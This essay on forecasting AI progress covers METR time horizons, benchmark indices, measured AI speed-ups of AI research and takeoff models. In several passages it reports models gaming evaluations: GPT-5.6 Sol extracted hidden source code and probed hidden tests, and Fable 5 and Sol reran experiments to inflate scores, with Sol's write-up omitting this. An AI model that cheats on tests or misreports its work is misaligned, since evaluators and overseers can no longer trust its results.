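Kwa and colleagues originally projected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. All three rates now give an earlier date. The week-long horizon reported in November does little to show which rate is right, because the three predicted dates for reaching it are only a few months apart.

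An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the growth rate. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would move later by 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at the 131-day rate. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon, because a test suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's measured horizon without changing the growth rate much.

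The choice of tasks still makes the dates less certain than they look. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and extends METR's trend line to tasks that take a working month or year. Its error bands reflect differences among the selected models but not uncertainty about METR's task sample.

### No known horizon equals AGI

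To turn this trend into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon would be enough. Nobody knows, partly because METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. A model might therefore handle a month of programming but only a few minutes of some other job.

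The human times also come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or an employee in their first week. When Kwa and colleagues timed people making real fixes to METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer about one to three hours.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, questions whether very long horizons mean anything. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. But people can divide a month-long project into pieces, and a team will often finish it sooner than one person would. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects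 of any size by splitting up the work.

Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But it shows how much the choice of threshold matters. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on the trend, guesses that AI companies would need models with horizons of about six months to double the speed of their research, and that AGI would follow. Going from 80 hours to six months, or 1,000 working hours, would take another 16 months at the 131-day doubling rate.

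A 50% success rate may also be far too low. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by the agent's 50% horizon. Under this model, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of 14 minutes or less. An employer might accept a lower success rate for code that is easy to check, but not for operating a power station.

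### Where the measurement breaks

METR's test suite had few difficult tasks left in 2026. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, so it relied on estimates for the rest.

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, a handful of tasks determined the result. METR's first confidence interval for that model was 6 to 98 hours, which it later corrected to 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

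Cheating caused an even larger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in others it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
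| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success is clearly too generous, because copying a hidden answer is little evidence that the model could have written it.

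The human times are uncertain too. Only 286 of the 558 attempts people made at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. METR averages only the successful times, which makes a task look shorter if slower workers tend to give up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Other plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the trend itself.

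The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated this relationship from data instead of assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found almost no increase in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

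### Passing the test and doing the job

SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, uses automated tests to check whether models can fix real problems in public software projects. The projects' maintainers also care whether other people can understand and maintain the code. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, because of poor code quality or breaches of the project's conventions.

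Kwa and colleagues looked for the same problem in their own tasks by scoring each task on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If that pattern holds for ordinary work, messiness will delay automation but not prevent it.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the pattern does not hold. Naam compared benchmark horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the company data suggested about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at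 Google.

Naam got the 26.7-hour figure by converting scores on another index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. METR's original suite was already unreliable in that range. Critics also objected that some of the companies' tasks might have been impossible. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a hundredfold gap.

Forecasts depend most on whether the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so with a doubling time of 131 days, real work would lag the benchmark by 22 months. Naam found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. If that continued, METR's trend would be of little use for predicting when AI could do a researcher's job, but four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend.

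For its November update, METR also tested models on work that no program can score. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models had still improved over a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar."

### Exponential or faster?

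If the trend is exponential, the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate but never becomes infinite. Some forecasters expect faster growth because an AI that could match people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Reaching that point would require each doubling to take less time than the last. Cotra's argument about divisible projects also supports faster growth, since it implies that going from one month to two requires less new skill than going from one hour to two.

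Suppose the first doubling after April 2026 takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take 131 ÷ 0.1, or 1,310 days, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. Yet this curve reaches a working month in May 2027, only seven weeks before the exponential one. The forecast would have lost much of its value by the time forecasters could clearly distinguish the two curves from measurements.

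METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth since then has been faster than that trend. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, so the post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

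Another possible explanation is that frontier models crossed much of Nguyen and Fithian's flat region between mid-2024 and early 2025, when a small gain in ability could have produced a large jump in the horizon. This can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward, because those models were all beyond the flat region. The horizon went from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in 407 days, or one doubling every 102 days. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no sign of the predicted slowdown either.

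None of this establishes that the doublings are still getting shorter. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Another commenter replied that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. The gap was good evidence against that curve, but a more gently accelerating one would have fitted the data about as well as an exponential.

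### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures progress by combining results from 41 benchmarks into one scale, rather than by using human working time. Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any single one to cover both old and new models. Epoch AI adapted the method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the model behind the index:

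expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. A computer estimates all of these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. A model gets a higher C for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a higher D if capable models do badly on it. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take.

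The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.2. Models at 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, respectively. Moving from 150 to 160 adds only ten percentage points to the score, and at that level a few faulty questions could hide the difference between two models.

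The index rose about twice as fast after mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, argues that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar amount only in late 2025. That timing is consistent with METR's finding, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen faster since October 2025. On nostalgebraist's reading, the two companies may each have gained a one-time boost from the same technique at different times, which would not imply that progress will keep accelerating.

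OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's code before any training on tasks. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. ECI and METR's capability index show no such speedup, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggested that benchmark scores also depend on how well a model uses a long output to work through a problem, a skill that can improve without better prediction.

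### How benchmarks distort the index

Combining benchmarks lets the series continue after one test saturates, but it still needs new, harder tests. As models approach full marks on the older tests, their ranking depends on the few that remain difficult. Errors can also build up along the chain of tests that connects an early model to a recent one.

The size of each step on the scale also depends on the statistical model. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares ECI with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't prove that ability is growing at a steady rate. The same post warns that the 2024 speed-up in both ECI and time horizons may be a shared measurement error, because researchers design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do.

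Developers also train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. So scores can rise faster than the ability to do other kinds of work, even if nobody trains on the test questions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index.

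## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

An AI system can speed up the people who build AI even if it can't match a good employee. If the speed-up is large enough, better AI will arrive sooner than past trends suggest and speed up research further. The forecasts made in late 2026 that predict the earliest arrival of transformative AI rely mainly on estimates of this speed-up, called uplift. Estimates published that autumn ranged from 1.3 times to 12 times, largely because they measured different things.

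### From faster coding to faster progress

A company that says AI has made it "four times faster" could mean any of the following:

- **Coding:** Its staff write programs four times as fast.
- **Research labor:** AI helps as much as if everyone worked four hours for every hour that passed, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.
- **Overall capability progress:** Its models improve four times as fast.

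A large coding speed-up can produce only a small gain in overall progress, because other parts of the work hold it back. The calculation has three steps. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, began with Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives:

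labor speed-up = (increase in code output)^0.5

Eight times the code is then worth a 2.8-fold speed-up in research labor.

The other two steps come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster people soon end up waiting for experiments. Better algorithms also account for only about two thirds of AI progress, while larger training runs provide the rest:

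algorithmic progress = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experimental compute)^0.45

overall progress = ⅔ × algorithmic progress + ⅓

The table applies all three formulas with no increase in experimental compute.

| Code output | Research labor | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 28× | 5.3× | 2.5× | 2× |
| 100× | 10× | 3.5× | 2.7× |

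Doubling overall progress therefore takes a 5.3-fold speed-up in labor, though that figure depends heavily on the exponents. Redwood Research considers labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the required speed-up between 21-fold (at 0.3) and 3.7-fold (at 0.7). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about 10-fold, partly because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and later ones take more work.

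The first step is also uncertain, because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. AI may write longer programs for the same job, and researchers may ask for programs they hardly need. In a METR trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this would lower Kwa's central estimate from 2.5 to about 2. The 2.5 figure leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

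### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure overall progress directly at one company, Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the team's conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

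The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted about equally well. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

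The starting period also matters, because Anthropic's models improved rather slowly before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying rate, could explain the pattern if only the public models are counted. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

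Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though they thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

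In Redwood's model, if AI's help to researchers were the only cause of faster progress, it would have to speed up their labor 2x for overall progress to reach 1.3 times the old rate, 5.3x to reach 2 times, and 12x to reach 3 times. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the rate of progress, the labor speed-up would be about 4x. This was much more than most outsiders had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted an overall speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

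### What researchers report

Anthropic's staff report even larger gains. In October 2026 they said, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. They answered with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In March, the median answer in an Anthropic survey had been 4. An earlier survey of heavy users, discussed in a forum thread by wunan, had a median of 2 and a mean above 3.

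People can honestly estimate how much AI speeds up their work and still give a misleading number. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 40 hours by hand. AI sped up that task 40-fold, but without AI the researcher would have skipped the dashboard, with little harm to the project.

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own productivity in earlier studies. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that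 both had exaggerated.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. Anthropic's early surveys were even weaker, with fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its size and framing, and because the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### What controlled trials found

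A controlled trial measures AI's effect on productivity without relying on people's impressions. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. AI made them about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial may have missed some of the work where AI helped most. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe in the form the study required.

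METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Feedbagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* quotes METR's conclusion that the data gave "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect. According to Kwa, developers had become so reluctant to work without AI that METR could not run a proper comparison. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become useful, but it doesn't show whether the gain was 20% or 200%. METR's only firm trial result therefore comes from models that were already far out of date by late 2026.

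### What researchers would give up

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an older model. The median researcher would give up 30% of the compute or 40% of the headcount, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). People may find this trade-off easier to judge than a speedup multiple, because they know what it is like to be short of computers or colleagues.

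In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) converted those answers into a labor speed-up of about 1.3. Under Redwood's formula, losing 30% of experimental compute multiplies algorithmic progress by 0.7^0.45, or 0.85, which a labor speed-up of 1.34 would offset. The answer about headcount gives almost the same result if research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers.

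This figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. If that model had made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were with no AI, the total speed-up would be about 2.

The estimates below show how much the answer depends on the question.

| Evidence | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Speed on assigned programming tasks | About 0.8 |
| OpenAI's trade-off question, November 2026, converted by Tadepalli | Research labor, compared with using GPT-5.2 | 1.3 |
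| METR's survey, early 2026 | Value of technical workers' output | 1.4 to 2 |
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | Research labor at Anthropic | 1.55 |
| Kwa's calculation, July 2026 | Research labor at Anthropic, from coding help alone | About 2.5 |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | Speed on technical workers' current tasks | 3 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | Self-reported output | 4 |
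| Anthropic's Slack poll, October 2026 | Self-reported speed | 12 |

The models also improved between March and October, so some of the increase in Anthropic's self-reports could be real.

### Is AI really the cause?

Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but later in November he argued that AI's help to researchers was a much smaller cause than METR believed. One of his objections concerns experimental compute, the computing power a company uses to test ideas before committing to a full training run. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but did not publicly rule out faster growth in experimental compute.

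If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its past trend implied, Redwood's model predicts that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast as before, even without help from AI. Speeding up labor by a factor of 3, instead of 5.3, would then be enough to double the old rate of progress. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably did expand its experiments, because a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would want to give them more compute.

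If that is why Anthropic expanded its experiments, AI still caused the extra progress indirectly. But the distinction matters for forecasting because better models can keep making researchers faster, while a company can shift chips to experiments only until it runs out of chips to shift. METR's team had seen internal figures on compute when it guessed that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration, but its reasons are not public, so readers can't check whether it allowed for this explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, Brinsa reports.

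Tadepalli's other main objection is that a large labor speed-up implies trades no researcher would accept. He had previously used a sevenfold speed-up to explain METR's result. In Redwood's model, a company with that speed-up would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute or 98% of its researchers than lose the AI. The second figure follows from the square-root rule, under which a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to a 49-fold increase in headcount. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. He also suggests that people who readily say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to describe the same gain as 1,100%.

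Cotra accepts that the required speed-up is extraordinary. She compares a tenfold speed-up to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, and says Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved as much by hiring more people, however many it hired. A large team can't replace one fast researcher when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If she is right that speed is worth so much more than headcount, the 98% figure is more plausible than it seems.

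The trade involving compute is harder to dismiss. Even the fourfold speed-up implied by METR's central estimates would make AI worth 82% of a company's experimental compute, but OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30% to avoid going back to GPT-5.2. Both findings could be right if GPT-5.2 was already very useful, or if Anthropic gets much more out of AI than OpenAI does. Otherwise, either the formula is wrong or METR has overestimated AI's contribution. Asking Anthropic's researchers how much compute they would give up to avoid losing AI altogether would help show which explanation is right.

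Google DeepMind's recent progress is also some evidence against AI having a very large effect on the speed of research. Tadepalli notes that its new Gemini models caught up on public benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance were already the main factor in who leads, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models.

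### Can AI do the research itself?

Researchers can also test AI by giving it a research problem to work on alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which models had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

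Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had been exposed to that method. Each had no internet access and 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains made outside the task's rules, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

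Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention that Sol had done the same. A human would have to check all such work carefully, which would use up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

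Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best AI score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, which suggests that AI had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on less tightly defined problems. Its two research questions came from unpublished conference submissions, so the agents could not have memorized the answers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote the papers, but the submissions' original authors reviewed both papers and rejected them.

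Two research questions and one training method are a small sample, and companies have stronger internal models and far larger computing budgets. OpenAI's internal tests are also mixed. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed about 75% of complex tasks on inference code, which runs a model after training. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can evidently do some tasks of that length while still failing many shorter ones.

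These failures are compatible with a large speed-up in human research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more of them. The human still chooses the ideas. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". A forecast that AI will take over research entirely therefore needs evidence of advances beyond those that have already made researchers faster.

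### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI's research work is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it was well short of such a doubling. In August its public risk report said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the indicators in that version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's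 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that the threshold had been met. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Cotra had argued a few days earlier that observed progress was already enough. The declaration is evidence of what people with access to Anthropic's unreleased models expect, but it does not confirm METR's estimate that progress has already doubled.

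## Modelling AI that improves AI

Forecasters turn estimates of uplift into dates by modelling the feedback loop between better AI and faster research. The loop strengthens as AI improves, but new discoveries become harder to find. Nearly identical equations can produce an intelligence explosion or a speed-up that fades, depending on which effect is stronger.

### The feedback loop

The models in use today descend from Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, which extended Cotra's biological anchors. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it, Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) added the wider economy, so that successful automation attracts investment, which buys more chips.

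METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reduces the loop to a few equations:

research labor = human labor ÷ (1 − share of tasks AI can do)

research output = (research labor)^α × (compute)^ζ

growth rate of software efficiency = research output ÷ (software efficiency)^β

effective compute = compute × software efficiency

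The first equation assumes that AI finishes its tasks so quickly that staff can spend all their time on the rest. If AI can do half the tasks, the staff get through twice as much work, and if it can do 90%, they get through ten times as much.

In the second equation, α determines how much extra labor speeds up research, and ζ determines how much extra compute does. If α is 0.5, ten times the labor produces only 3.2 times the research. Kwa used values of α between about 0.1 and 0.35, well below the 0.55 in Redwood Research's formula.

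In the third equation, ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is 0.5, a company whose software is already four times as efficient needs twice as much research to improve it by another 10%.

The last equation completes the feedback loop, because AI can do a larger share of the tasks as effective compute grows. Kwa models this share with an S-shaped curve. Going from 50% of tasks to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, a wide range because little is known about this step.

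### When progress speeds up and when it fades

If AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips, doubling the efficiency of its software lets it run twice as many AI researchers. Forecasters use a returns parameter, r, for the number of times software efficiency doubles in the long run each time research labor doubles. In Kwa's equations, r is α ÷ β.

If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies enough extra labor to make the next doubling come sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

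The table shows two invented runs. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and doubling the AI labor raises research output by 50%. In the first run, each doubling of efficiency requires 35% more research than the one before, which makes r 1.35. In the second, it requires 65% more, which makes r 0.81.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.35: months for this doubling | r = 1.35: months in total | r = 0.81: months for this doubling | r = 0.81: months in total |
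|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 5.4 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| 5th | 3.9 | 25 | 8.8 | 37 |
| 10th | 2.3 | 39 | 14 | 96 |
| 20th | 0.8 | 53 | 37 | 344 |

Twenty doublings make software about a million times as efficient. The first run reaches that point in under four and a half years and the second in nearly 29. But after two doublings they are only about five weeks apart, so they would be hard to tell apart from early measurements.

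In the first run, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Real software would reach physical limits first. The second run is also unrealistic, because companies keep buying chips, and growth in compute can sustain rapid progress even when r is below 1.

### Estimating the returns

The obvious way to estimate r is to compare past growth in research staff with past gains in efficiency. Suppose a company's staff doubles every year while the efficiency of its algorithms triples, which is about 1.6 doublings. If staff growth caused all of the efficiency gains, r is about 1.6 and full automation would set off an intelligence explosion.

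But the company's compute grew too. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, and labor and compute matter equally, the same history implies that r is only about 0.67. An explosion would then also require additional chips. Researchers can't easily settle the question with historical data, because staff and compute have usually grown together.

The paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates progress after AI takes over AI research, relying mainly on trends in how efficiently developers can reach a fixed level of performance. It acknowledges that guesswork and subjective judgment significantly influence its results.

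The AI Futures Project instead asks how quickly AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. It combines estimates of how much more the best researchers learn from an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other skills, and how fast ideas get harder to find. Under Lifland's central estimates from December 2025, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the group's simulations, the doublings got faster.

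Diminishing returns matter even before full automation. Cotra points out that AI's help has to keep growing just to sustain a faster rate of progress.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, first released in December 2025, is the most detailed public version of this loop, with 33 parameters by Kwa's count. The user supplies forecasts of the leading company's compute and research staff, along with estimates of how quickly AI skills improve. The model then repeats these steps:

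1. It multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
2. It converts effective compute into the share of coding tasks that AI can do. Tasks that still need people hold back the rest, since fast work on one part of a program is a poor substitute for missing work on another.
3. It combines coding labor with experimental compute to calculate how many useful experiments the company can run. Extra coders have diminishing returns, as in Kwa's version.
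4. It multiplies the result by research taste. In the December version, a one-in-a-thousand researcher had 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI replaces the human researchers whose taste it exceeds.
5. It uses this research effort to improve software efficiency, with an allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and returns to the first step.

An Automated Coder is an AI that could, working alone and using no more than 5% of the company's compute, match all of the company's present-day human coders working without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also have the research taste of the best human researcher. To estimate when TED-AI and superintelligence will arrive, the model converts research skill into general ability, a step its developers call very rough. Forecasters' central disputes include whether success at AI research would carry over to other fields so easily, and Tadepalli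 notes that METR's findings at Anthropic do not bear on this question.

Running the model many times with different parameter values gives a range of dates. With Lifland's December values, superintelligence followed AC within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. He raised those figures to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

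### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

To produce a date for AC, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an AC would require. At first, this estimate came only from METR's time horizons. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods.

The forecaster extrapolates METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon an automated coder (AC) would need. In December 2025, Kokotajlo put that requirement at an 80% horizon of three years, while Lifland put it at about 130 years.

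**Revenue.** The forecaster fits a curve relating a leading developer's annual revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guesses how much revenue a company with an AC would earn. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

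**Uplift.** The forecaster estimates how much AI speeds up coding today and how quickly that speed-up is growing. The August forecast gives this method the most weight, because it is easier to estimate the speed-up an AC would provide than its time horizon.

Kokotajlo's simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. He put coding uplift at 2 in August 2026, expected uplift minus 1 to double every five months, and thought an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20:

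number of doublings = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2

At five months each, 4.2 doublings take about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 | AC date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
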